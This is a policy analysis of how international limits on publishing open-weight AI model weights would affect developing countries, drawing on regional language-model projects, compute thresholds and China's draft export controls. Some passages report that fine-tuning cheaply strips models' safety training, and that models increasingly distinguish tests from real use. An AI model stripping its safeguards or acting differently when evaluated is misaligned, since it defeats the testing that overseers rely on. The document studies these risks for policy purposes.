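# Developing countries' stakes in international restrictions on open-weight AI models

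## What are open-weight models, and what would an international restriction on them be?

An open-weight model is an artificial intelligence (AI) model whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. Weights are the numbers, billions of them in a large model, that are set during training and determine the model's output. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights private and offers the model only as a service. OpenAI and Anthropic keep their strongest models closed. Most of the capable open-weight models are Chinese, including DeepSeek V4.1-Flash and Qwen3.8 (Hedlin, 2026, *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*).

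The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of developing a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars. Few developing countries can pay that, so for most of them published weights are the main way to get their own copy of an advanced model. Some researchers and officials want to limit publication of the most capable models' weights, possibly through an international body. No such body exists, so any account of how one would behave must be inferred from proposals and comparable institutions.

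### One assistant, two routes

A health ministry might want an assistant that answers nurses' questions in the national language, which commercial chatbots handle badly. It can buy access to a company's model through an application programming interface (API). The ministry's software sends each question over the network to the company's servers, which run the model and send back the answer. The ministry needs no special hardware, but the questions leave its premises, including any patient details they contain. The company also sets the price, decides when to retire a version and can end the service.

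The ministry can instead download an open-weight model and run it on its own servers. Its engineers can then fine-tune it, which means training it further on a small dataset, such as several thousand nurses' questions with good answers in the national language. This adjusts the weights slightly to suit that language and job. The model works without an internet connection, and no foreign company can switch it off. But the ministry needs engineers, electricity and, for a large model, expensive graphics chips (GPUs), and it has to find and install fixes for any flaws itself.

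The two routes overlap a little, because some companies let customers fine-tune a closed model through the API, as Bengio and colleagues record for OpenAI's GPT-5. The ministry could therefore adapt a model without having its weights, though the adapted version would stay on the company's servers. An open-weight model is also not necessarily open source. Most developers who publish weights do not release the training data and code, so the ministry could run such a model for years without learning what texts it was trained on.

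### The case for restriction

Publishing a model's weights is irreversible. Hosting sites such as Hugging Face can take a model down, which stops many casual users, but anyone who has kept a copy can run it or post it elsewhere. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) stress in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that a developer can release a closed model's weights later, but nobody can recall them after release. The framework comes from the safety organisation Concordia AI and Z.AI, a Chinese company that publishes weights, so the concern is not limited to companies that sell closed models.

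Safeguards are also easy to remove. Developers train models to refuse requests such as help with a weapon, but further training can undo that. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) cites an experiment in which Lermen and colleagues undid the safety training of Meta's Llama 2-Chat 70B for under $200 of computing. Fine-tuning on harmless data sometimes weakens safeguards too, so the ministry could damage them by accident even if it trained the model only on nurses' questions.

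Users can also remove the safeguards of closed models. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) emphasizes a test in which Qi and colleagues broke the safeguards of a closed OpenAI model through the company's own fine-tuning service, using ten examples and spending less than $0.20. This is a fair objection to equating closed with safe. But a company that finds such abuse can shut the account and withdraw the altered model, which it cannot do when the weights are public.

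Once the weights are released, Tse and colleagues write, developers cannot observe how people use them, detect patterns of abuse or trace an incident to its source. Lopez Conte (2026), in *Open-source AI and its implications for international security*, published by the UN's disarmament research institute, warns of the models' spread to malicious non-State actors and finds that policy is lagging behind. Because both the files and the risks cross borders easily, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) treats managing open-weight risks as a mutual interest of states.

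Researchers have not settled how much danger publishing a model's weights adds to what people can already do with existing models and other tools, which they call the marginal risk. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* reports that in 2024 the US telecommunications agency NTIA concluded that the evidence did not yet justify restrictions, but that government should build the capacity to monitor and act. Models have improved a great deal since. According to Hedlin, by July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute put the cyber capabilities of leading open-weight models only four to seven months behind those of the best closed ones. Yet *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) still lists the added risk over closed models as unclear. Bengio and colleagues also point out a weakness in measuring marginal risk, since each release may add only a little to the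 one before and the total can still grow large.

The largest open-weight models take so much hardware and skill to run and fine-tune that Tse and colleagues expect well-resourced actors to account for most of the misuse risk at the frontier. These requirements limit who can misuse the models, but they also keep health ministries in poorer states from using them.

### The case for release

Researchers outside the company can study an open-weight model directly, including internal workings that an API does not expose, to check the developer's claims and look for biases or security holes. Being able to adapt the model matters more to the ministry. Bengio and colleagues give fine-tuning for under-resourced minority languages as an example of what weights allow, and they warn that without such access, communities in low-resource regions risk being excluded from the benefits of AI.

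Open weights can also lower prices, even for people who never download a model. Any company with servers can offer an open-weight model, so competition among hosts pushes prices towards the cost of computing, as the Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* explains. The developer of a closed model has no rivals selling the identical product.

Open weights also make users less dependent on the provider, the argument that Gomes, a special adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, develops furthest. He argues that restriction without some governed alternative would deepen reliance on foreign cloud companies and push use into places where nobody supervises it. The first claim is true almost by definition, but the second is less certain. His evidence includes a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips and a survey in which 69%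 of organisations suspected or knew that staff were using prohibited AI tools, but these cases concern hardware and office rules. Weights that a developer never publishes cannot spread through informal channels unless someone steals them, so whether use became unsupervised would depend mostly on whether another producer kept publishing models of similar strength.

The two camps disagree less about weaker models than it may seem. Bengio and colleagues accept that when a model is not capable enough to be dangerous, the benefits of releasing it may outweigh the added risk, depending on the risk tolerance of whoever decides. The dispute is over the most capable models and who should make release decisions.

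### Three kinds of restriction

A single state can control exports by forbidding its own companies to publish certain weights, or by making them apply for a licence, as China's draft rules of October 2026 would do for some advanced models, according to Shivam (2026), in *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem*. Such a control must take effect before the weights are published. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls can still work, but only at the right chokepoints. The ministry has no say in the decision, though it can use models from another country.

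Producer states (in practice the United States and China) could also adopt matching rules, each enforcing the same release threshold under its own law. Suppliers of nuclear and military technology already coordinate export controls this way, through the Nuclear Suppliers Group and the Wassenaar Arrangement. Gomes thinks such regimes work reasonably well for physical goods but much less well for software, citing the failed attempt in the 1990s to restrict exports of strong encryption. This would be the harshest form of restriction for the ministry, which would lose its alternative supplier and still have no say in the rules.

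An international release authority would get its power from an agreement among states, and would itself approve, delay or refuse the publication of model weights. This is the only form of restriction that could give countries without frontier developers a formal role in decisions, and the size of that role would depend on seats and voting rules. The authority would also bind developers in developing countries, whom an agreement between the United States and China might not cover.

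### How a release authority might work

The sequence below is a reconstruction. It assembles steps that researchers have recommended for developers or for neighbouring institutions.

1. Notification. A developer planning to publish weights above the release threshold informs the authority beforehand. The threshold could be an amount of training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used in training. EU law already presumes high-impact capabilities above 10²⁵ FLOP, but it attaches duties to that line, not a need for permission to publish. Compute is easy to count. It is also a blunt measure, since a smaller model that someone has fine-tuned for harm can stay far below the line.

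2. Testing. The authority's staff, or laboratories it trusts, examine whether the model gives real help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. Because users can strip the safeguards, the testers would have to fine-tune the model maliciously themselves, as *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* recommends for worst-case assessment. Even then they could miss something: Bengio and colleagues report that models more often distinguish a test from real use than they did a year earlier.

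3. Decision. The authority approves, delays or refuses. It could also choose something in between, such as the restricted channels that Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, suggest for frontier models, where only credentialed researchers may download the weights, or outsiders work with the model in a closed environment without holding them.

4. Appeal. The developer asks an independent panel to review a refusal. Gomes would let civil society organisations challenge the decisions of his proposed oversight system. A government that had counted on using the model might want the same right.

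5. Monitoring. After an approval, staff track misuse and ask hosting sites to remove harmful versions. After a refusal, they need some assurance that the developer is guarding the weights against theft, and Bengio and colleagues doubt that present security would stop the most capable attackers.

Because released weights cannot be recalled, the authority deciding on a release could never correct a mistaken approval, though it could reverse a mistaken refusal a year later. Officials acting in good faith would therefore have a reason to wait, and the delay would do the most harm to countries that could not train a substitute.

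### Who has proposed such a body

Gomes proposes an international body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities. It would negotiate safety standards, certify compliance through verification mechanisms built into chips, and audit disputed cases. Among other things, it would check how much compute a training run had used and whether the developer had completed safety evaluations. Penalties would start with compulsory remediation and closer monitoring, then rise to suspension of certification and finally referral to an enforcement body. Gomes gives the body no veto over publication, and he argues against relying on access restrictions alone. But he would also require models at roughly the current frontier to run on registered installations, to prevent unauthorised copying. If the weights work only where a registry allows, a ministry does not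 hold them in the way that makes open weights attractive, so for the strongest models the plan could come close to a restriction.

He also lists forerunners among scholars and practitioners. Maas and Villalobos catalogued seven institutional models for international AI governance in 2023. Klein and Patrick examined the bargain in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which states that renounce nuclear weapons and accept safeguards get access to peaceful nuclear technology. Robinson proposed in 2025 that the UN convene an International Artificial Intelligence Agency, with a first version by 2028.

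*Beyond the Binary* comes closer to a rule on release. Özcan and colleagues, of the Centre for Future Generations in Brussels, want openness in proportion to demonstrated safety, and say developers should not release a model at all if they cannot do so safely. They admit that this may leave most of the world without access to some models. But the "international oversight bodies" in their scheme, such as the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, share information and develop common benchmarks but do not license releases.

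Infostart's *Tudósok százai így tennének pórázt az AI-ra* (2026) reports that in October 2026 some 400 scientists from 34 countries, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, called for a body that would set containment standards for the whole industry and publish a register of serious safety incidents. Those tasks concern how companies test and contain their systems. A body with binding authority over the publication of weights would go further than any of these proposals.

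India's minister for information technology, Ashwini Vaishnaw, wrote in his foreword to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* that "responsible openness" of models and fair access to compute and data are essential for India and the Global South. That wording does not show whether India would accept an approval body. Gomes holds a post in Brasília, but that does not make his paper Brazilian policy.

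### Why developing countries do not share one interest

The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) judges that most states depend on AI systems that they cannot build, inspect, audit or fully adapt. The form of that dependence varies. Lehdonvirta and colleagues, cited by Gomes, found public cloud computing regions in only 39 countries, and regions with GPUs in only 30 of those. They distinguish a "Compute North" with chips fit for training models, a "Compute South" with chips fit for running them, and a "Compute Desert" with no GPUs on offer. The count covers only public clouds, so it misses machines that governments or universities own. It describes states' circumstances but cannot by itself predict how they would vote on a restriction.

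If a country has its own model developers, they would have to apply to a release authority. They might have to wait for permission to publish, perhaps from officials of countries where their competitors are based. They might also gain if stronger free models from abroad stayed off the market. But the absence of those models could hurt other firms in the same country. Shivam reports uncertainty for Indian businesses that build on DeepSeek's and Alibaba's models.

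A state that adapts foreign models is like the health ministry. It could keep using its current assistant, since no authority can recall it, but it would lose the next version and any improvements a better base model might have brought in the national language. Such a state would care about where the threshold is set and how fast it changes.

The right to download a frontier model is of little practical use to a state with almost no computing hardware. Some small models run on conventional servers, so a threshold that exempted small models would leave such a state most of what it can use directly. It would still pay higher prices if the restriction left fewer foreign hosts competing to serve open-weight models over the network. Its government might reasonably accept limits on frontier weights in exchange for chips and electricity. That trade would look much worse to a state whose own companies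 had to ask permission.

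## What do developing countries use open-weight models for?

The best-documented use of open-weight models in developing countries is to build national and regional language models. A public institute takes a model that an American or Chinese company has trained, trains it further on local languages and facts, and publishes the result for ministries, schools and companies to build on. Projects in Southeast Asia, Latin America and Nigeria have worked this way.

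| Model | Base model | Parameters (weights) | Backers | Main languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEA-LION v4.5 | Alibaba's Qwen3.6 | 27 billion | Singapore's National Research Foundation | Burmese, Filipino, Indonesian, Malay, Tamil, Thai, Vietnamese |
| Latam-GPT | Meta's Llama 3.1 | 70 billion | Chile's National Center for Artificial Intelligence (CENIA) and the development bank CAF | Spanish, Portuguese |
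| N-ATLaS | Meta's Llama 3 | 8 billion | Nigeria's federal government, with the start-up Awarri | Hausa, Igbo, Yoruba, English |

Singapore is wealthy, but it belongs to the G77, the main bloc of developing countries at the UN. Its state-funded programme AI Singapore makes the SEA-LION language models for all of Southeast Asia. The paper *SEA-LION* describes an earlier version in two forms, one built from Meta's Llama and the other from Google's Gemma. In 2025 the programme switched to Alibaba's Qwen3-32B, according to TechNode's *Singapore's national AI program drops Meta model and switches to Alibaba's Qwen* (2025). Alibaba had trained that model on 36 trillion tokens, the word fragments in which language models process text. AI Singapore and Alibaba then trained it on another 100 billion tokens in Southeast Asian languages, less than 0.3% of the original amount.

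AI Singapore could change suppliers because several companies had published their models' weights, but it still needs someone to keep publishing suitable base models.

Latam-GPT had a budget of $550,000 from CENIA and CAF, according to IntelliNews' *Chile launches Latam-GPT in push for regional AI sovereignty*. Its makers present it as a public good that governments, universities and companies can adapt. Nigeria's government partnered with Awarri, a Lagos company, in September 2024, according to TechCabal's *Nigeria wants an AI that speaks like its people* (2025). A year later, the government released N-ATLaS and four speech-recognition models.

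Training a model of Latam-GPT's size from scratch would have been a much bigger undertaking. In *LatamGPT*, a set of slides about the project, Florez (2026) estimated that training a 70-billion-parameter model on 2 trillion tokens would take 39 days on 128 of Nvidia's H200 GPUs. This is optimistic, since every chip would have to run near its advertised peak throughout. Latam-GPT's further training used 300 billion tokens, which on the same assumptions would take about six days. Since 2 trillion tokens is far less than Alibaba's 36 trillion, the model trained from scratch would probably have been weaker as well as more expensive.

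### How Llama became Latam-GPT

CENIA and more than sixty partner institutions started from the base version of Llama 3.1 70B. A base version only continues the text it receives, because its developer has not yet trained it to answer questions. Starting from Llama 3.1 70B determined how much memory the finished model would need and how dated its general abilities would be, since Llama 3.1 came out in 2024.

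The partners then collected roughly 230 billion words of regional text that they had permission to use. Brookings' *Latam-GPT and the search for AI sovereignty* mentions court decisions from Buenos Aires, library records from Peru and school textbooks from Colombia.

The developers then continued pre-training the model, repeating the original training procedure on the new text. The model predicts the next token, and the training software compares the prediction with the real text and adjusts the weights slightly to make the right token more likely. Over billions of repetitions, the model learns regional facts, but it can also lose some of what it learned earlier, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. The developers then fine-tuned the model on examples of requests with good answers, so that it would answer a question instead of continuing it.

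The developers published Latam-GPT's weights on Hugging Face on 1 June 2026, without any test scores. *What LatamGPT Knows (and Doesn't)* (Araujo, 2026) therefore independently tested the model in Spanish against Meta's question-answering version of the same Llama model and two newer, smaller open-weight models. The scores below are percentages of correct answers.

| Test | Latam-GPT 70B | Llama 3.1 70B | Gemma 4 31B | Qwen3.6 27B |
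|---|---|---|---|---|
| CHOCLO: Latin American culture, 104,847 questions | 39.5 | 37.6 | 31.3 | 27.1 |
| Trueque: Latin American culture, 500 questions | 54.2 | 51.6 | 67.0 | 46.0 |
| MMLU-ProX: academic subjects | 45.8 | 61.5 | 82.9 | 77.8 |
| MGSM: school mathematics | 78.8 | 88.8 | 90.8 | 86.8 |

Latam-GPT scored about two points higher than Llama on CHOCLO, a test from the same project, but almost sixteen points lower on academic subjects. Araujo suspects that catastrophic forgetting caused the lower score but cannot confirm it, because the developers have not released the weights from before the fine-tuning. Latam-GPT also beat Llama on Trueque, but only by 13 questions out of 500, which could be chance. Each result comes from a single run, and an OpenAI model judged the answers to the cultural questions.

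The Gemma column matters more for a debate about restrictions. Google's model has less than half as many parameters as Latam-GPT and no special Latin American training, yet it scored nearly 13 points higher on Trueque and 37 points higher on academic subjects. The regional text still helped with CHOCLO's more obscure facts, but for most other purposes a Latin American ministry would have gained more from a newer base model than from the regional training. Araujo asks whether the region should put its effort into data, which can improve any later model, rather than into one set of weights that newer releases soon overtake.

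### Larger gains in Nigerian languages

N-ATLaS improved much more with far less text, about 392 million tokens according to the model's documentation, Awarri Technologies' *N-ATLaS-LLM*. Its developers skipped the long stage of continued pre-training and went straight to fine-tuning on questions and answers. They took material from existing datasets and Nigerian news sites, and produced more with Google Translate and OpenAI's GPT models, whose translations people checked. Nigeria's open model was therefore made using closed American services as well as Meta's weights.

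*How much did N-ATLaS-LLM move the needle?* (2025), a community evaluation on Hugging Face, compared N-ATLaS-LLM with Meta's question-answering version of Llama 3 8B on seven kinds of task. The average score rose from 24.4 to 38.4 in Yoruba, from 27.7 to 38.7 in Igbo and from 28.9 to 44.1 in Hausa. Scores rose by roughly ten points more in each language when the prompt included a few worked examples. The gains varied widely by task. In Yoruba, accuracy at sorting news by topic rose from 23.7% to 64.9%, while accuracy at judging whether one sentence follows from another rose only from 36.6% to 39.4%.

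N-ATLaS probably also learned to answer in the form the tests expect, which may explain some of this improvement. English scores rose too, from 30.8 to 68.4 in reading comprehension, although Llama already knew English well. N-ATLaS's makers report that its Yoruba is still poor, with human judges rating it 2.69 out of 5, compared with 4.21 for English.

Adaptation may have helped so much more in Nigeria because Llama had learned a great deal of Spanish but very little Yoruba. Two projects with such different methods cannot establish that this holds generally, but if it does, the countries with the most to gain from adapting a model are those whose languages commercial developers have neglected.

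Neither evaluation included a closed model. *Leveraging Wikidata for Geographically Informed Sociocultural Bias Dataset Creation* (2026) compared another regional model, PatagonIA, which specialises in Chilean Spanish, with GPT-4.1-mini, one of OpenAI's smaller closed models. PatagonIA did not outperform GPT-4.1-mini. Latin Americans might still want something better than GPT-4.1-mini, because when tested in Spanish it answered 88.0% of the questions about Spain correctly but only 81.5% of those about Spanish-speaking Latin America.

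### What hardware the models need

A computer running a model has to hold all of the model's weights in memory, so it needs at least the number of weights multiplied by the bytes each one takes up. Developers commonly use 2 bytes (16 bits) per weight, so N-ATLaS, which has 8 billion weights, needs about 16 GB. Engineers can shrink a model by quantisation, which means rounding each weight so that it takes fewer bits. At 4 bits (half a byte) per weight, N-ATLaS needs 4 GB and fits on an ordinary laptop.

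Latam-GPT needs 140 GB of memory at 2 bytes per parameter, which is more than the 80 GB on an Nvidia H100 chip. At 4 bits per parameter, it needs only 35 GB. A model with 2.8 trillion parameters would need about 1.4 TB even at 4 bits. Storing it would take at least 18 H100s, not counting the memory needed for the text it is processing.

The rule works well in practice. AI Singapore's *Qwen-SEA-LION-v4.5-27B-IT* lists a memory requirement of about 55 GB (51.1 GiB) for the 27-billion-parameter model, and the formula gives 54 GB. Rounding the weights seems to reduce performance only slightly. For the previous SEA-LION, with 32 billion parameters, AI Singapore's *Qwen-SEA-LION-v4-32B-IT-4BIT* reports an average loss of less than 0.3%. Alibaba Cloud's *Alibaba Qwen powers AI Singapore latest LLM* claims that this model runs on a laptop with 32 GB of memory, which is plausible for the 4-bit version,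 since its weights take up 16 GB. Both figures come from organisations with an interest in the model, and an average can hide larger losses in particular languages.

A laptop may be enough for one clinic, but a national service has to answer many people at once and needs servers with GPUs. Adapting a model is harder still, because full training usually takes around 16 bytes of memory per parameter, or about 1.1 TB for a 70-billion-parameter model. The computer has to store each weight along with data on how it is changing that weight. Awarri reduced the memory it needed by choosing a small model and compressing this extra data.

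Few developing countries have such hardware at home. The study by Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins found public cloud regions with GPUs in only 30 countries. Gomes reports that the study counted 49 of these regions in the United States and China combined, and 52 in the rest of the world. Computing power is even more concentrated. According to figures from the research group Epoch AI that Gomes cites, the United States has about three-quarters of the world's GPU cluster performance and China about 15%, leaving roughly a tenth for everyone else.

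A country without GPUs can rent them abroad, but then its data leaves the country, much as it would with a closed model. It can instead run a small model on conventional servers, which Gomes considers a partial way around the hardware barrier because somebody else has already done the expensive training. This doesn't solve a lack of electricity or internet access. *An Open Door*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that only a quarter of people in sub-Saharan Africa have reliable internet access. A small model that works offline could help some of the others, if they have power and a device to run it on.

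### Who is actually using them?

The regional models do not seem to have many users yet. In late July 2026, LatamGPT's Hugging Face page listed 891 downloads. N-ATLaS had 259 in a month, and none of the commercial hosts that serve models through the site offered it. Downloads are a poor measure of use, because a person may download a model and never open it, a ministry may serve thousands of people from one download, and users can share copies elsewhere. Still, downloads in the hundreds are not evidence that public services across either region already run on these models.

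The licence for Nigeria's model discourages large deployments. Any organisation with more than 1,000 active users in a 30-day period needs a separate commercial agreement, and Awarri Technologies states that the model is not enterprise-grade. A Nigerian health ministry would have to negotiate such an agreement before offering the model to all the country's nurses. The government and the company can also withdraw permission from anyone who breaks the licence terms. National ownership of an adapted model therefore does not guarantee the freedom people associate with open weights.

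Evidence from particular sectors consists more of plans than of results. CSIS describes remote medical consultations, disease detection, crop monitoring and chatbots that answer pupils' questions about their own curriculum. Some of these uses rely on open image-recognition models rather than language models. Meta's DINOv2 and Segment Anything, for example, can be used to build systems that spot damaged crops or flooded land in photographs, although a lack of local data limits how well they work. CSIS also cites forecasts that by 2030 the world will need 44 million more teachers, a third of them in sub-Saharan Africa, and could be short of 10 million health workers. These forecasts don't show that open-weight assistants are filling the gap, and the presence of court decisions in Latam-GPT's training data doesn't mean that any court uses it.

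Better data exist on which models scientists use. In *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?*, Dunivin (2026) searched 21 million scientific articles and identified 157,446 that used language models in research between January 2023 and June 2026. About 40% of these relied on a single family of models, which suggests that the researchers were using the models as tools rather than comparing them. Among these single-family articles, the share using OpenAI's GPT models fell from 80.9% in 2023 to 44.2% in the first half of 2026. The share using open-weight models reached 44.0%, and Qwen accounted for half of that.

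China is responsible for much of the shift. After adjusting for other differences between papers, Dunivin estimates that those from Chinese institutions used a Chinese open-weight model 37.1% of the time and another open-weight model 15.0% of the time. For papers with no visible link to China, the figures were 9.2% and 18.5%, so a little over a quarter used open weights. Those papers come from a mix of rich and poor countries. Open-weight use is probably lower among the general public in developing countries, because most people are less able than scientists to run a model themselves and anyone with a phone can use a closed chatbot.

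Download counts can understate how much open weights matter outside China, because they don't include people who use apps built on the models. Someone who uses an app made with SEA-LION, for example, may never learn which model it contains. The evidence does rule out a simple division between developing countries that rely on open models and rich countries that buy closed services. Rich countries also build on foreign weights. Rakuten AI 3.0, which Japan's government helped fund, turned out to be based on DeepSeek V3, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *Open Models Are Becoming a Tool of Chinese Statecraft*.

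### What weights cannot supply

Open weights alone may give a country little control over its AI. *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026) recounts that in 2025 Malaysia launched what it called sovereign AI, which was DeepSeek's model running on Huawei chips, and retracted the announcement within a day amid pressure from the United States. Malaysia could download the model throughout, but the trouble came from the hardware and from its relations with the United States.

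Sharma, a law professor at Fordham University, argues that Chinese companies give weights away partly to sell related products such as cloud services and chips. Huawei has opened a cloud region in Egypt and promised to train 150,000 people in sub-Saharan Africa. African projects to build sovereign AI also rely heavily on American clouds and grants. A guarantee that weights will stay available would help a country that depends on foreign clouds and funding much less than it would help Singapore, which has its own engineers and public funding.

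For now, Sharma considers the dependence on Chinese models shallow because a ministry can still retrain its system on an American one. SEA-LION's move from Meta's models to Alibaba's supports this by showing that a capable team can switch. Sharma sees a deeper dependence on the next release, and Latam-GPT's results support that view. CENIA can keep using Llama 3.1, but about two years after its release, both of the smaller models that Araujo tested far outperformed it on academic subjects.

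SEA-LION also depends on new releases for distillation. AI Singapore made version 4.5 by training the 27-billion-parameter model to imitate the much larger Qwen3.5-397B. The smaller model learned from the probabilities that the larger one assigned to possible next tokens, and obtaining these in full usually requires the larger model's weights. At 2 bytes for each of its 397 billion parameters, the larger model takes up almost 800 GB, far more than most public services could afford to run every day. But AI Singapore needed it only during training. A rule that left the 27-billion-parameter base available but kept the larger model's weights private could still have made SEA-LION worse.

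## Would limits on the most capable models reach the ones developing countries use?

The models that Singapore, Chile and Nigeria have adapted are small by frontier standards, so limits on the most capable models would probably not apply to them at first. The limits could still affect the models that replace them. How soon that happened would depend on whether officials based the limits on training compute, model size, ranking, or performance on tests of dangerous abilities.

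### The compute behind the adapted models

Engineers commonly estimate training compute from a model's parameters and the number of tokens it trains on:

training compute (FLOP) ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

For each token, running the model takes about two operations per parameter, one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to adjust the weights takes about four more, for a total of six. A mixture-of-experts model sends each token through only part of its network, so the formula counts only the parameters that process that token, called active parameters.

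Llama 3.1 70B, from which CENIA made Latam-GPT, has roughly 70 billion parameters and was trained on roughly 15 trillion tokens. Training it therefore took about 6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²), or 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Continuing to train an 8-billion-parameter model on 100 billion tokens takes about 4.8 × 10²¹ FLOP, some 1,300 times less. The table applies the same formula to the projects in the previous section, assuming that the developers used each token once.

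| Training run | Parameters | Tokens | Compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, base of an earlier SEA-LION | 32 billion | 36 trillion | 6.9 × 10²⁴ |
| Llama 3.1 70B, base of Latam-GPT | 70 billion | 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10²⁴ |
| Latam-GPT's further training | 70 billion | 300 billion | 1.3 × 10²³ |
| That SEA-LION's further training | 32 billion | 100 billion | 1.9 × 10²² |
| N-ATLaS's fine-tuning | 8 billion | 392 million | 1.9 × 10¹⁹ |

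The EU's AI Act sets a training-compute threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, and California's SB 53, a law on the safety practices of frontier developers, sets one of 10²⁶. Neither law bans publication, but a release authority might well borrow one of these figures. The two base models in the table reach more than 60% of the EU threshold but less than 7% of the Californian one. If Alibaba had trained a 70-billion-parameter model on the same 36 trillion tokens, it would have used 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP and crossed the EU threshold. Its 32-billion-parameter model would have needed more than 500 trillion tokens to cross the Californian one.

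Adapting a model adds little compute. Latam-GPT's further training added about 2% to the compute Meta had used to train Llama. But the rule's drafters would have to decide whether an adapted model's total includes the compute used to train its base. If it did, every national version of a restricted model would need approval too, even if a ministry had changed very little.

### China's draft export controls

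China has drafted the closest thing so far to a real release threshold. On 16 October 2026 its commerce and science ministries issued Announcement 48, which would add 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to a catalogue of those that companies may not export or may export only with a licence. According to ChinaTalk (2026), companies would need a licence to export the weights and other core technology of a large model that meets any of three criteria:

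- at least 10²⁶ FLOP of training compute;
- at least 2 trillion parameters;
- a place in the global top ten on a mainstream ranking.

Press reports disagree about whether meeting one criterion is enough to trigger the controls. According to Bloomberg's account in The Straits Times, *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026), the controls would apply to models that were trained on "important data" and also either have 2 trillion parameters or rank in the top ten. On that reading, a company could publish a very large model without a licence as long as it didn't train the model on such data.

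This reading is probably wrong. *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal, describes compute, size and ranking as alternative conditions and important data as a separate ground for control. Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) separates them in the same way. In *CAICT Warns of a Robotics Bubble*, Colville, an analyst at the Australian think tank ASPI, also concludes that a model needs to meet only one of the three criteria.

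The separate entry on important data could matter to developing countries because neither law firm mentions a minimum model size for it. A small model could need a licence if its developer trained it on important data, which China's cyberspace regulator defines broadly as information whose leak may endanger national security, the economy, social stability or public safety. Jincheng Tongda & Neal describe exceptions for data that anyone can lawfully obtain, and for models that meet further safety conditions if important data make up no more than 0.1% of the total.

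Another entry covers high-performing systems for translating Chinese and China's ethnic minority languages. Mongolian is a minority language in China and the national language of Mongolia, a G77 member. If the entry includes Mongolian, some of the best technology for translating it could require a Chinese licence, whatever the model's size.

#### How the draft treats open weights

The draft is much more lenient than a ban on publication. It does not cover weights that are already public. For new open releases above the thresholds, the commerce ministry promises automatic licences that would let exports proceed almost as soon as companies report them, according to Xie and Huang's Xinhua report, *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》* (2026).

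Companies could also offer covered models to foreigners through an API, app or website without a licence, and put "lightweight" versions on users' own devices. But installing a covered model on a customer's servers abroad would count as an export, though automatic licences would be available for lower-risk arrangements such as the Chinese company's own overseas cloud. A health ministry that wanted a Chinese company to install a covered model on the ministry's premises would face more paperwork than one that sent its patients' details to the company. It could run the model on its premises without that paperwork only if the developer had published the weights and the ministry's engineers could install them.

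It is unclear how automatic the licences would be. Colville notes that China has no established procedure for issuing them for technology, and that those for imported goods usually take ten working days. He expects the ministries to monitor releases more than obstruct them, but they would gain a way to delay or block a release later. He says slow handling of ordinary licences disrupted the supply of Chinese rare earths.

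One part of the announcement took effect immediately. Until the revised catalogue comes into force, companies must register before transferring a listed technology abroad or licensing it for use there, and they must judge for themselves whether a technology is listed. According to ITHome's *DeepSeek、MiniMax 已顺利履行登记手续，完成开源和海外授权使用*, a Chinese state broadcaster's social media account claimed on 22 October that DeepSeek and MiniMax had already registered and completed open releases and overseas licensing. If true, this took at most six days, which is quick, but the broadcaster has an interest in making the system look easy, and smaller companies may not get the same attention.

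The consultation closed on 15 November, and the ministries do not appear to have announced a final catalogue since. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026), dated 3 December, still describes the rules as a proposal. This is only weak evidence of the rules' status in December, because law firms may publish notes weeks after writing them. Jincheng Tongda & Neal's note, for example, is dated 17 November but relies on documents up to 17 October.

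### Which models the draft would catch

No released Chinese model was known to have reached 10²⁶ FLOP of training compute by 20 October 2026. ChinaTalk cites Epoch AI estimates that the largest Chinese training runs used roughly 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. An international limit set at 10²⁵, the EU's threshold, would therefore cover China's largest models, but a limit set at 10²⁶ would not.

The size criterion can catch large models that the compute criterion misses. Chinese companies are short of chips and often build mixture-of-experts models, which have many parameters but use only a few of them at a time. The name of Alibaba's Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B indicates 2.4 trillion parameters, of which 95 billion are active. If Alibaba trained it on 36 trillion tokens, as it did Qwen3-32B, the formula gives about 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The model would need about 175 trillion tokens to reach 10²⁶ FLOP, but it is already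 well over the size limit.

ChinaTalk counts only three other Chinese models with more than 2 trillion parameters: Kimi K3, ERNIE 5.0 and Qwen3.8 Max. Meituan's open model LongCat-2.0 has 1.6 trillion, according to Trivium China (2026). Some companies might design models to stay just under the limit. This would do little for a health ministry, which could not afford to run a model with 1.9 trillion parameters either.

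The ranking criterion is by far the broadest. It covers overall performance, specialised abilities, safety, training efficiency and usage, and the draft does not specify which rankings count. HK01's *最新AI評測出爐* reports that DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Qwen3.7-Max and Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro came close to fifth place worldwide in a ranking by the Chinese testing group SuperCLUE. UDN's *陸AI模型獲評世界第1 並列美巨頭衝擊矽谷* reports that the open model GLM-5.2 placed in the top three of another ranking and first for coding among available models. Newer releases may have since displaced some of these models, and the draft uses a model's rank at the time of export.

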